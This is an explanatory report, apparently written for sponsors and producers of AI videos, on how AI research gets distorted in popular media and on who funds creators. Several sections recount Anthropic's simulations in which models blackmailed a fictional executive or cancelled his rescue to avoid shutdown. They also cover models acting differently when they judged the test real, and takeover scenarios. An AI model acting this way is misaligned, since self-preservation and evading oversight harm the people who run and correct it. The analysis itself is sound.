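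Sponsors can measure a video's effect, and how much of it lasts, before they commit to a series. They could adapt the design of *Foreign influencer operations* (2026), an experiment on pro-China influencers. Participants answered surveys before and after using a setting that mirrored TikTok, and were asked to sign a petition condemning the Chinese government over the Tiananmen massacre. At the end, the experiment was explained to them and they saw opposing views. An AI version could place the sponsored video in a similar feed, use the creator's usual material as the control, and follow up three months later. The $38,000 estimated earlier for the first session of such a test is too much for a single $100,000 video but reasonable for a sponsor planning ten.

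## Simplifying technical claims without distorting them

Every explainer leaves things out, and most omissions are harmless. A simplification becomes a distortion when it leads the audience to believe something the source does not support. A video can therefore distort its subject even if every sentence in it is true. Funders who measure only how many viewers change their minds will count misled viewers as successes.

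Material about AI often presents a staged test as a real event, a scenario as a forecast, one expert's opinion as the field's view, or an old result as current. It also often reports a measure of ability without the 50% success rate it is based on. The easiness effect can make any of these distortions more believable.

### From "blackmail" to "murder"

Drew Spartz of the Species channel told a group of creators in Berkeley that one of his videos flopped until he changed one word in its title, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. The video was about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Spartz replaced "blackmail" with "murder" because of a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's research paper. He said the video then reached 10 million views.

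In June 2025 Anthropic published results from simulations that tested 16 models from several companies, including OpenAI and Google. Each model handled email for a fictional company, usually with a stated goal such as serving American interests. The company's messages showed that an executive named Kyle Johnson was having an affair and would shut the model down at 5 p.m. Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's flagship at the time, threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 79%, the lowest rate of the five models in the main chart.

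Anthropic had ruled out the gentler options. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) reports that in some versions, colleagues' emails showed they had already tried and failed to change Johnson's mind. The researchers wrote that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*).

Spartz's detail comes from a second scenario, which Willison describes in *Agentic Misalignment*, partly from Anthropic's published code. Johnson is stuck in a server room at 67°C with too little oxygen. An automatic system will call emergency services in 30 seconds, and the model has a code that cancels the call. A note beside the code warns that using it may affect the occupant's safety. Of the ten models Anthropic charted, with 100 runs each, seven cancelled the call more than half the time, and Claude Sonnet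 3.7 never did. Anthropic called the setup "extremely contrived" and labelled the environment "highly unrealistic" in its chart caption.

Playing in the World Game's *AI's go rogue in the service of self-preservation* (2025) reproduces the narration of what is almost certainly Spartz's video. An accompanying sheet, *Sources for No, Seriously, an AI Blackmailed a Researcher To Avoid Shutdown*, links 25 claims to sources by timestamp. Few producers provide that much sourcing, and the sheet's percentages mostly match Anthropic's.

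The trouble is in the opening lines, where the narrator claims that an AI model blackmailed an employee. The sheet supports this with a Fortune (2025) article whose summary calls the test fictional. Seconds later, the narrator claims that an AI model "literally tried to murder a company employee". The source for that is a Newsweek story, listed as "AI would kill humans to avoid shut down". By saying "tried" instead of "would", the narrator presents a hypothetical as an event. The streamer Asmongold TV titled a reaction to the video *AI just tried to kill someone to avoid shutdown*, which makes it sound like that week's news.

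"Blackmail" is better supported than "murder". The models did write threatening emails, but to a fictional man, so the title also needed "in a test". There is some case for "murder". Salib, who teaches law at the University of Houston, uses it too, because the models cancelled the call when Johnson's death served their goal. But he also tells readers that this was a simulation with limited options, and that the rates don't predict how often AI email managers would blackmail their bosses. The most accurate short description is that most of the models let a simulated man die. FOX 5 New York's headline, *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds*, includes most of that, but not the word "simulated".

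The most serious mistake a viewer could make is to think that somebody was nearly killed. About 40 seconds in, the narrator mentions an "experimental sting operation" and a scenario with a human worker, but never explains that the worker was invented. Viewers may also think that the AI created the danger. The website Wccftech wrote that a model intended to cut off the room's oxygen. In the test, an accident had trapped the worker, and the model cancelled his rescue.

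The narrator also lists "Claude Sonnet" among the models that tried to kill more than 90% of the time. That was true of Sonnet 3.6, at 93%, but Sonnet 4 cancelled the call in 22% of runs and Sonnet 3.7 in none. The video applied the highest rate to the whole Sonnet family. Errors like this may matter more than words such as "murderous", since Hou and colleagues found that human-like wording barely changed readers' opinions.

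### Scenarios told as forecasts

The video ends by advertising another, which the narrator says covers an "evidence-based takeover scenario" and shows "exactly how" a superintelligent model could take over. That video is probably *AI 2027: A Realistic Scenario of AI Takeover*, which appears in a listing of videos by Species.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027 in April 2025. The scenario narrates the following years almost month by month and has two endings, one in which AI wipes out humanity and one in which a small group of people stays in control. A scenario like this describes one way events might go, without the probability that a forecast would attach. Detail makes a story easier to believe but less likely to come true, because each added event is one more thing that has to happen. If a story has five steps, and each has a 70% chance once the earlier ones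 have happened, the chance of the whole story is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Someone who found every step believable would probably guess much higher.

Calling such projections "evidence-based" also hides how much they depend on judgment. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, pointed this out about the AI Futures Project's timelines model in a January note on its measurements. Changing only the model's assumption about how sharply future progress accelerates can move the projected arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

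By November 2026, people were drawing opposite conclusions from new data. METR had estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its earlier speed, which thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* put several months ahead of AI 2027's timeline. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* used OpenAI's internal data to argue that the length of tasks AI completes in real work was growing much more slowly than the scenario projects. Both could be right, because one concerns the pace of research at one company and the other the length of everyday tasks at another. A script can report this dispute in two sentences, but doing so is awkward when the video's title has already described an AI takeover as "realistic".

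### One expert told as the field

The narrator of the murder video says the blackmail results "are endorsed by the godfathers of AI", presumably meaning Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The source sheet lists a clip of each man talking about self-preservation in AI, but it dates both to 2024, so neither can be an endorsement of an experiment published in June 2025. The sheet lists no other source for the claim.

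Even a real endorsement would have been the opinion of two people. Another title on the Species list, *You Have No Idea How Terrified AI Scientists Actually Are*, attributes terror to a whole profession, although surveys of AI researchers have found wide disagreement.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's article on AI safety creators generalises in the other direction, stating without citing a survey that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. That claim depends heavily on the word "imminent". Readers would be unlikely to guess from it that most of the experts Field surveyed thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

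A script can avoid both errors by naming the person and adding a survey result, as in "Hinton says 10% within a decade isn't unreasonable. In a 2023 survey, the typical AI researcher said 5%, with no deadline."

### The missing 50%

METR's time horizon is probably the most quoted measure of AI progress, and one of the most often misquoted. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the time people typically take on tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. METR records how long skilled people need for each task, has an AI model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance is 50%. The best models in the paper reached about 110 minutes.

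A model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours, because it is usually several times faster than a person at the tasks it completes. It also can't be relied on to complete every task that takes a person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and gave mixed results on the rest.

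Technical claims often lose their meaning when a writer tries to put them in simpler words. *How AI Is Learning to Stay on the Job*, an investment newsletter from Banyan Hill, correctly mentions that models fail about half the time at METR's time horizon. Its next sentence then says that, "in plain English", the chart shows how long an AI can keep working before it gets stuck or needs help. METR rejects that reading in its FAQ.

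The headline of Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, omits the 50% success rate. In the METR update behind the story, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the best public models reach up to 27 hours of human work, about three and a half working days. A manager who gave such a model ten 27-hour jobs should expect about five failures, without knowing in advance which five. In its January note, METR points out that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

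The headline also mentions that AI "still fails the judgment test", which many summaries leave out. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the designs useful. The horizon also applies mainly to software work, and METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer tasks. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described the trend as AI "getting twice as good" every seven months, which left out both the task length and the kind of task.

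The numbers are also much less exact than they look. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For another model, the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). A video could fairly describe the first result as "several hours", but a bar chart that shows one model 10% ahead of another gives viewers a ranking that the data can't support.

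### Old results told as current

Banyan Hill's *The Future of Work Just Changed* told readers that "today" some AI systems can stay on track for nearly an hour. The newsletter is undated but was online in May 2026, and the figure is for models from early 2025. By January 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was already about five times higher, so the outdated figure makes AI look weaker than it is.

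The seven-month doubling time that Coast FM broadcast in February 2026 was out of date in the same way. A month earlier, METR had noted that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, or a doubling every three and a half months. The November update puts the doubling time at 3.6 months. Over a year, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 and a 3.6-month doubling time by about 10, so a presenter who uses the old figure will understate a year's growth by a factor of about three, if the trend holds. On 3 March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake that had affected its published measurements, so even a script that used the latest figures in February would have needed checking.

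The blackmail experiment has also become dated. Viewers in late 2026 will still hear the narrator of the murder video say that these are "the very same models that you use today", but the Jerusalem Post reported that Anthropic's models stopped blackmailing in the company's tests from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards.

Later research has also undercut the video's explanation. The narrator traces the blackmail to training that rewards high scores and so teaches models to cheat. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered whether training had accidentally encouraged the behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without the tools an agent uses. In an unfamiliar situation, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it, probably drawing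 on science fiction from its training data. Spartz couldn't have known this in 2025, but creators who reuse the clip now can take it into account.

Saying that Anthropic has fixed the problem would also be a distortion. Training on scenarios similar to the test brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but the model still misbehaved in very different situations far more often than later models did. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of training can make misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

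### Why titles drift towards the stronger word

On YouTube, most people decide whether to watch a video from its title and thumbnail alone. Views depend on how often YouTube shows the video and what share of people click, and YouTube recommends a video more widely when people click and keep watching. If putting "murder" in the title doubles the share who click, and YouTube then shows the video to twice as many people, views rise fourfold. The title's accuracy affects views only if viewers feel cheated and leave.

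Spartz's experience fits this account but is weak evidence for it. He changed one title on one video, with no comparison, and only his own report of the result is public. Some videos become popular weeks after release for reasons unrelated to their titles.

A misleading title also reaches many people who never hear the explanation. If 5% of showings led to a click, a video with 10 million views would have had its title shown 200 million times, though often to the same people. Even among those who click, accuracy later in the video doesn't fully correct the first impression. Ullrich Ecker and colleagues (2014), in *The effects of subtle misinformation in news headlines*, found that misleading headlines affected what people remembered and inferred from an article even when they had read it.

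The best defence of the change is that a careful title would have taught far fewer people. Suppose the video would have stopped at 100,000 views under "blackmail". If half of its 10 million viewers now believe that a real person was in danger, 5 million have been misled, but the other 5 million have learned about a real experiment, fifty times as many as the old title would have reached. Whether that outcome is better depends on how the misled viewers react when someone tells them that the employee never existed. Some will stop trusting everyone who warns about AI. A funder also can't assume that no title could have been both accurate and interesting.

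Sceptics are also tempted to oversimplify. Naam claims in the title of an essay that the charts "are wrong", but mostly argues in the text that people who extrapolate from them overestimate what AI can do in real work. METR's chart measures performance on a set of tasks, and METR has published a list of ways people misread it.

### Checking a script

A producer can catch most of these errors before filming with seven steps:

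1. List every factual claim, including what the pictures imply.
2. Find the primary source for each one. A news story about a paper doesn't count.
3. Record the conditions: what the researchers tested, how often, compared with what, and what counted as success.
4. Ask a specialist to look for errors, and a sceptic to look for anything a hostile reader could fairly call misleading.
5. Compare the title and thumbnail with the list. Each should match a claim on it, at the same strength.
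6. Put dates in the narration, since a clip loses its description when people share it.
7. Correct mistakes where viewers will see them.

Here is a script that needs all seven:

> Last year an AI tried to kill a worker who was about to switch it off. AI can now do a full week of human work on its own. Scientists expect it to take control by 2027.

The first three steps give this list:

| Claim | Primary source | What the source supports |
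|---|---|---|
| An AI tried to kill a worker | Anthropic's report, June 2025 | Seven of ten models usually cancelled a rescue call for an invented man, in a test that closed off other options |
| AI can do a week of work on its own | METR's update, November 2026 | Half the time, the best public models complete mostly software tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours |
| Scientists expect a takeover by 2027 | AI 2027, April 2025 | One group wrote a scenario with two endings, and no survey of scientists found this |

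A first rewrite of the opening might be "In a 2025 simulation, most AI models cancelled a rescue call for an invented boss who planned to replace them." A specialist would probably accept it. A sceptic would object that the models had little else to choose from, which is a fair complaint and takes five words to meet. The finished version reads:

> In a 2025 simulation that left them few choices, most of the AI models tested cancelled a rescue call for a fictional boss who planned to replace them. By November 2026, the best public models could succeed about half the time on software jobs that take a skilled person 27 hours. Some researchers fear that such systems will escape our control within years, and others doubt that they ever will.

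It is 29 words longer, which adds about 12 seconds when read aloud. "AI Tried to Murder Its Boss" would fail as a title, because no line on the list contains a real boss. "7 of 10 AIs Let Their Boss Die in This Test" would pass. Nobody knows whether it would attract as many clicks, but a producer can show both kinds of title to a small sample of people and ask what they think happened.

Two outside readers at $1,000 each would have added just over 1% to the cost of AI in Context's first video.

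Errors will still get through, and corrections may only partly undo them. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020), which pooled 32 studies, found that corrections worked better when they came from the original source of the false information, and worse after a delay or when people had heard the claim repeatedly. On the whole, they didn't completely remove its effect.

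A creator can't replace a YouTube video after publishing it, but can change the title and thumbnail the same day and pin a comment that states the error. A note in the description is nearly useless because few viewers open it. If the mistake was in the main claim, the creator should correct it aloud in the next video, where regular viewers will hear it. METR's dated log of changes to its measurements is a good model for a channel that publishes its sources.

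### What accuracy costs

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) found that people who read that a figure was uncertain noticed the uncertainty but trusted the number and its source only slightly less. Producers often fear a larger loss of trust. The paper reports five experiments with 5,780 participants, including one on the BBC News website. Most of the drop in trust came from uncertainty expressed in words, and giving a numerical range barely reduced it.

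For a script about METR's measure, "somewhere between 2 and 20 hours" is therefore probably safer than "experts aren't sure". But the experiments used facts about subjects such as migration and global warming, not forecasts of a catastrophe, where the range could run from almost 0% to almost 100%.

A creator might accept slightly less trust from viewers, but not less interest. In *Caveats in Science-Based News Stories Communicate Caution Without Lowering Interest*, Luke Bott and colleagues (2019) gave people news reports with and without a caveat. The caveats made the findings sound more tentative without making the stories less interesting. This may not hold on YouTube, where viewers can click away, as Bott's readers could not.

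*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Petroc Sumner and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the studies behind them and with 668 news stories. Of the releases about animal research, 36% exaggerated what it meant for humans. When a release did this, 86% of the resulting stories did too, compared with 10% when it didn't. Exaggerated releases seemed to get little or no extra coverage. Although the gap is very large, the study was observational, so it can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news.

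In AI, the company that built a model often plays the role of the university press office. Anthropic's report defines the behaviour it found as cases where models "independently and intentionally choose harmful actions", and Hou and colleagues reproduced that wording in their reading packet on dangers. The report also includes the caveats about closed-off options and artificial prompts. A creator who quotes the definition accurately but omits those caveats can still mislead people, so there is good reason to read past a company's summary.

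Sumner's result is encouraging for press officers, but it may not apply to YouTube. Journalists deciding which press releases to cover can read the study, whereas viewers choose videos by their thumbnails.

Nobody appears to have audited a random sample of AI videos for accuracy, so we don't know how common any of the five distortions is, or which side is more prone to them. An audit would be simple to run and would cost less than one good explainer video. Two coders who disagree about AI risk could each check the claims in 50 randomly chosen videos, some from advocacy channels and some paid for by AI companies, and report how often they reached the same verdict.

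### When caution misleads

Adding a warning to every sentence can mislead people as badly as Spartz's title did. A viewer who hears that the Anthropic test was fictional, contrived and unrealistic will reasonably conclude that it meant nothing. But in control runs without a threat or a conflict over goals, no model resorted to blackmail, and one model leaked confidential information in only one run, according to Salib. The models also behaved badly in versions of the test that gave them no explicit goal. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage only reduced its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

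The test may have understated the problem if the models knew it was a game. The most common reason given for dismissing the result is that they probably did. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of runs when it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real, and in 6.5% when it stated that it was in a test. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision, so this evidence is suggestive at best, but it is a reason for more concern.

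Another reassuring claim is now out of date. In June 2025 Anthropic wrote that it knew of no such behaviour in real use, by its own models or anyone else's. That was accurate then, but a presenter who quotes it today without the date gives a false impression, because in the summer of 2026 agents operated by three AI companies broke into other organisations' systems. Those break-ins were different from the blackmail in the simulation, but it would be wrong to tell viewers that misbehaviour happens only in the laboratory.

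A workable rule is to keep a caveat if removing it would change what a viewer believes happened, and cut it otherwise. The word "invented" should stay, because without it people think a man nearly died, but the number of runs per model can go. The blackmail test could be summarized this way: "When researchers gave AI models a reason to blackmail a made-up executive and no better option, most of them did it, and when they took the reason away, none did."

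## Who pays for videos about AI, and on what terms

Advocacy groups on both sides of the AI debate pay for videos, and so do companies selling AI products. Few publish their contracts, so the public learns the terms mostly from recruitment pages, journalists and creators who turned down offers. These sources probably make the typical deal look worse than it is, because creators who are happy with a deal have little reason to describe it.

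### Sponsorships and grants from safety groups

ControlAI's sponsorship of a *SciShow* episode is one of the better documented deals because Hank Green has commented on it. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he wants viewers to meet a variety of views on AI, and pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with critics of AI companies' hype and with a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The newspaper doesn't report the fee, who approved the script or how the episode identified its sponsor.

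The Future of Life Institute (FLI) runs its media accelerator more like a grant programme. Creators apply, and by April 2026 FLI had funded 30 projects. According to the application form, FLI plans to spend $100,000 a month, or $1.2 million a year. If it spent that much and backed 30 projects a year, each would receive $40,000 on average, but its actual spending isn't public.

The Frame Fellowship requires 60% of a fellow's output to deal with AI's effects on society, which can mean job losses as well as catastrophe. The rule doesn't set what conclusions fellows must reach. One fellow, Janet Oganah, mostly covers AI through work and careers for a TikTok audience that is about 70% women.

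Critics often ask who funds these groups. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, are among the AI safety movement's most influential donors, and both were early investors in Anthropic. Pro-industry super PACs accuse the movement of promoting regulation that would favour the company. Moskovitz's philanthropy declined to comment to The Philadelphia Inquirer, and Tallinn didn't respond. The investments are a conflict of interest, but they don't show that either man ordered or influenced a particular video.

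Some shows get money from their viewers instead. During a livestream in July, *Doom Debates*, Liron Shapira's programme about AI risk, asked for tax-deductible donations through Manifund (Shapira 2026, *Anthropic's AI Went on a Hacking RAMPAGE, Leopold's Fund CRASH*). Donors know what they are paying for, but they also tend to agree with the host already, which creates its own pressure on what the host says.

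### Paying ordinary people to post

FLI also has a campaign called Protect What's Human. Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), a Chinese commentary critical of both camps, reports that FLI announced it on 9 February 2026 with a budget of up to $8 million. The accelerator would take nearly seven years to spend that much. The first round went to five US states. In North Carolina, $1.2 million paid for advertising on local television, streaming services and social media.

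The campaign also recruits people to make their own posts, through a public-relations firm called People First. Its recruitment page asks for construction workers, teachers, parents, musicians and veterans, and repeatedly refers to hard work, family, faith and freedom. Recruits can have any number of followers. They write drafts to a common framework, revise and publish them, and are paid 10 to 15 working days later. Huxiu doesn't report the fee per post or how the posts identify FLI.

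These terms give the funder far more control than an ordinary grant does, because the funder sets the framework and can ask for changes before publication. Huxiu concludes that the campaign manufactures public opinion. That goes too far if it means that the people in the videos are insincere, since a teacher may have worried about AI long before anyone offered to pay her. But even if she is sincere, viewers who think her post is spontaneous will overestimate how many people care enough to speak up unprompted.

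### The offer to Sabine Hossenfelder

On 5 September 2026 the theoretical physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder told her viewers that someone had offered her money to warn that AI would kill everyone. According to Huxiu, she said the offer came from a lobbying firm that promised a high fee but would not name its client. The firm had already written the script and chosen which papers she should cite and how frightened she should look, and it left little room for changes. She turned the offer down. She also said that other people pay for videos with the opposite message, and that most such deals go undisclosed.

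This account rests on her word. Huxiu could not trace the offer to whoever was behind it, so there is nobody to confirm or deny it. In *Everybody Who Isn't "Viewers Like You"*, the physics blogger 4gravitons (2026) says the offer "apparently" came from effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI, but cites no evidence beyond her video. Neither Huxiu nor 4gravitons names an organisation or includes a funder's reply.

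The two accounts also describe different deals. In Huxiu's version, the client wanted to control Hossenfelder's words and even her face. 4gravitons writes about educational grants, which are normal. On this view, a presenter who teaches settled facts can take money to cover a subject, as *Sesame Street* does, but Hossenfelder's followers come for her independent judgment, so the firm approached the wrong person.

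The distinction between a teacher and a critic is useful, but it doesn't justify the offer she described. As 4gravitons recalls, American public television read out the names of its funders before thanking "viewers like you", while this client wouldn't give its name even to the presenter. The claim that AI will kill everyone is also not settled, unlike the alphabet, so a science teacher who read it from a client's script as fact would mislead a class, even if the grant were a normal one.

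### Campaigns around the Center for AI Safety

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, supports creators most visibly through Team Human, which launched on 3 October with more than 60 creators, including Mark Rober and Kurzgesagt, according to the Center's *AISN #83*. The creators ask followers to sign a statement calling for a global slowdown in AI through international agreements. According to the pledge form on Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, the Center will deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

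According to Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026), the campaign says no creator was paid to join. It acknowledges that the Center separately sponsors videos about AI safety and says creators must label these as sponsored. The Center could therefore pay a creator for one video, and the same creator could sign the statement unpaid in another. Viewers would need a list of sponsored creators to check that the two are separate. Drew Spartz of Species is one of the campaign's three founders.

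The Center for AI Safety also funds music. It ran a songwriting contest with HiiiWAV, a creative-technology incubator in Oakland. The contest had $25,000 in prizes, and the judges included the Center's own AI safety experts. The winner was a folk song about what people lose when machines make art. In the same week, the Center co-hosted an invitation-only retreat in Los Angeles for actors, creators, philanthropists and media executives. The Center disclosed its role in both events in a press release.

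Less of this is made public when organisations spread material through other people's accounts. Huxiu describes a job the Center advertised in June, with a salary of $120,000 to $160,000. The duties included finding creators, and people who cut long videos into short clips, to keep passing on the Center's content. The advert called this building "the amplifier network". The advert is good evidence that the Center planned to do this. Huxiu infers that many of the fears that seem to appear all at once in people's feeds come from this kind of organisation, but it has no data on how many.

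Irreplaceable, a student campaign launched on 28 August, is harder to trace. It wants a pause in AI development and public control of the technology. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* reports that it was recruiting organisers at $2,000 a week to coordinate walkouts at more than 100 colleges in October. Each organiser would look after about a dozen large campuses and run a programme for digital creators. On that basis, 100 campuses would need nine organisers, costing $18,000 a week. Protos doesn't report whether the creators are paid.

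Irreplaceable's privacy page names an education fund and an action fund but no donors. Protos, which is openly hostile in tone, links the campaign to the Center for AI Safety. Jeremy Ornstein, a strategist for Irreplaceable, also works at the Center, and the founder of an AI safety fellowship said the campaign originated there. These connections make the Center's involvement likely, but they don't show that it pays the organisers, and the money in either fund could come from someone else. Protos includes no response from the campaign or the Center.

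### Build American AI's $5,000 videos

Build American AI is a nonprofit on the industry side. It is tied to Leading the Future, a super PAC that claims more than $140 million in donations and pledges. In May 2026 the magazine WIRED reported that creators with mid-sized TikTok audiences were getting offers of $5,000 for a single video in its campaign. WIRED's reporting has reached other outlets in slightly different forms. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* describes two phases:

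- In the first phase, creators posted about family routines or personal productivity and spoke well of American AI.
- In the second, marketing agencies encouraged them to warn that China's progress in AI threatened American jobs, data privacy and national security.

In the suggested scripts, creators made these points while cooking or looking after children. One creator who accepted sat or stood in front of an American flag and talked about AI in her daily life. Others refused because they disliked the emphasis on China or didn't want to turn lifestyle videos into political messages.

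IBTimes UK calls the scripts "suggested", while Huxiu writes that creators followed the script they received and warned that safety rules would make the United States lose the technology race. Only the contracts could show whether creators had to follow the scripts, and so how much control the funder had. In both accounts the message came from the campaign, and Huxiu adds that creators could be paid within days of posting.

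Some of the posts were marked as advertising but didn't always make clear who was paying. A viewer could know that a mother's remarks about American AI were an advertisement without knowing that technology investors had an interest in them.

Leading the Future's backers include the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to Huxiu, OpenAI told WIRED that the company had no organisational link with the super PAC and had given it no money. Both can be true, because an executive can donate as an individual. The Philadelphia Inquirer, however, lists OpenAI itself among the backers of super PACs that attack "doomers".

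The super PAC Leading the Future held $51 million in cash in April. At $5,000 each, 1,000 videos would cost about a tenth of that, although the nonprofit is a separate organisation and may have a separate budget.

This campaign may also have a less open side. Lorenz and Johnston, in *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, link the super PAC to several accounts that mocked its opponents with crude memes. One of them, "Doomers are dumb", appeared on X ten days after Build American AI filed its founding documents. At first it posted generic jokes. In October, around the time Build American AI began campaigning publicly, the account turned to AI and started arguing with "Jonathan Doomer", a self-described AI sceptic who began posting about AI the same day. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't by itself prove who ran either account.

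### What tracking links revealed

Web addresses revealed the largest set of apparently undisclosed payments. In November 2026 the Midas Project, an AI safety and transparency watchdog, published Philip Dowdell's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* in Model Republic. Dowdell identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably been paid to promote articles about AI over more than a year. Many of the articles attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" or defended selling Nvidia's chips to China. Dowdell counted at least two dozen AI campaigns, each promoting one article.

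Links in the influencers' posts usually sent readers through an address at mycreator.studio before opening the article. The address included a code for the influencer and the campaign, so somebody was counting each influencer's clicks. Dowdell connects mycreator.studio to Urban Legend, a right-wing influencer-marketing company, through two pieces of evidence. An older domain that WIRED had identified as Urban Legend's was already sending readers through mycreator.studio in 2021. Many of the destination pages also had "urban_legend" in their addresses as the source of the traffic.

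Code from Urban Legend's web app, archived in December 2023, contains terms under which the company pays creators for "conversions", such as clicks or sign-ups. One influencer, who had shared more than 100 of the tracked links, publicly invited others to become paid influencers through Urban Legend. Payment is therefore very likely across the group as a whole, but less certain for any one person, because the terms are nearly three years old and someone whose link drew no clicks might have earned nothing.

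Dowdell therefore writes that the influencers were "likely" paid. Cybernews' *80+ influencers paid to promote Nvidia sales in China* drops the qualification and reports that industry groups "paid them all", though it concedes there is no conclusive link to Nvidia. Nvidia gains from more chip sales, but so do other companies, and the Trump administration supported the sales for its own reasons.

Only one post was labelled an advertisement, and it mentioned Build American AI. Others promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, a senior policy adviser at Innovation Council Action. The group is linked to David Sacks and doesn't name its donors. Schachtel's byline suggests that the group had an interest in the campaign but doesn't show who paid for it. Urban Legend takes clients with conflicting aims, and three of the promoted articles were cautious about AI or in favour of safety measures, so someone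 with opposing aims may have used the same network.

The website Trending Politics marked four of its five articles in these campaigns as sponsored, but people who saw only an influencer's recommendation on X would have missed that label.

Urban Legend declined to comment. According to Cybernews, a new tracking domain appeared after the Midas Project contacted the company, and the influencers' links ran through it the next day. The change could be an attempt to hide the network, and either way it will make the next investigation harder. Dowdell published the data behind the findings, so people who distrust a safety group's research can check it.

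### Paying creators to promote products

The largest reported fees come from companies promoting their own products. Google and Microsoft have paid some creators between $400,000 and $600,000 each for campaigns lasting several months, according to unnamed sources who spoke to CNBC (Shibu, 2026, *Google and Microsoft Are Willing to Pay Content Creators Up to $600,000*). Other AI brands pay up to $100,000 for a post. A $600,000 fee is more than three times what AI in Context's first video cost. Jack Lepiarz, who has more than 7 million followers, turned down $20,000 to promote AI image tools because he thinks the technology will make it harder for ordinary people to earn a living.

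Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is paying influencers to convince you to use ChatGPT* reports 61 Instagram posts with OpenAI's two partner hashtags in June, 122 in July and 141 in August. The count misses paid posts without a hashtag, and some of the rise could come from creators labelling posts more consistently. The posts cover subjects such as parenting and fitness. In one, a parent used ChatGPT to help her children with maths homework.

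Advertisements like this contain no argument for or against regulating AI, and most viewers who notice the hashtag will understand what they are watching. The concern is that a creator who earns a large part of their income from OpenAI may hesitate to make a video about its safety record, although none of this reporting shows that this has happened. After OpenAI took creators to a luxury retreat in New York in August, some followers accused them of compromising their independence, and at least one creator appeared to remove a video about the trip.

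### The dispute over Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, and his post on X warning that AI might kill everyone before the decade is out passed 170 million views. Pirate Wires, a publication focused on Silicon Valley, later reported that a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, had worked with him. It cited two people familiar with the arrangement and an email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview on 9 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*.

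On 9 September Bret Baier of Fox News asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out", and Coxon answered "Not at all". He also told the Washington Post that he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before he posted it. RedState, a conservative site that treats the denial as false, quotes the exchange with Baier in full.

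The email is dated the day after Coxon's announcement, so it doesn't contradict what he told the Post. If he knew that the firm was working for him when he spoke to Baier, his broader answer was wrong. RedState also reports that DEY. had booked interviews for Nate Soares in advance, to coincide with the announcement, which would suggest that the firm knew about it beforehand. But Soares's institute is one of DEY.'s clients, and the firm would have had good reason to book him once AI risk was in the news.

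Coxon told the Post that about ten people in a group chat had helped spread his post, apparently after it went up. Huxiu, citing a CNN interview, reports that friends helped him polish the wording and that he lined up the first reposts in advance. Elon Musk called the episode a "psyop", but Huxiu found no firm evidence from anyone that it was one. Neither Coxon nor DEY. answered Pirate Wires' requests for comment, and none of these reports claims that anybody paid him. The firm's role remains disputed, but it doesn't affect whether his warning is correct.

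### The terms side by side

In the last column, "documented" means that the payer or the payee has acknowledged the arrangement, or that a public recruitment page describes it. Coxon is missing because nobody has reported a payment.

| Funder | Payee | Control over content | What audiences were told | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Established YouTube creators, including *SciShow* | Not reported | Sponsorship is public, but wording in the videos not reported | Documented |
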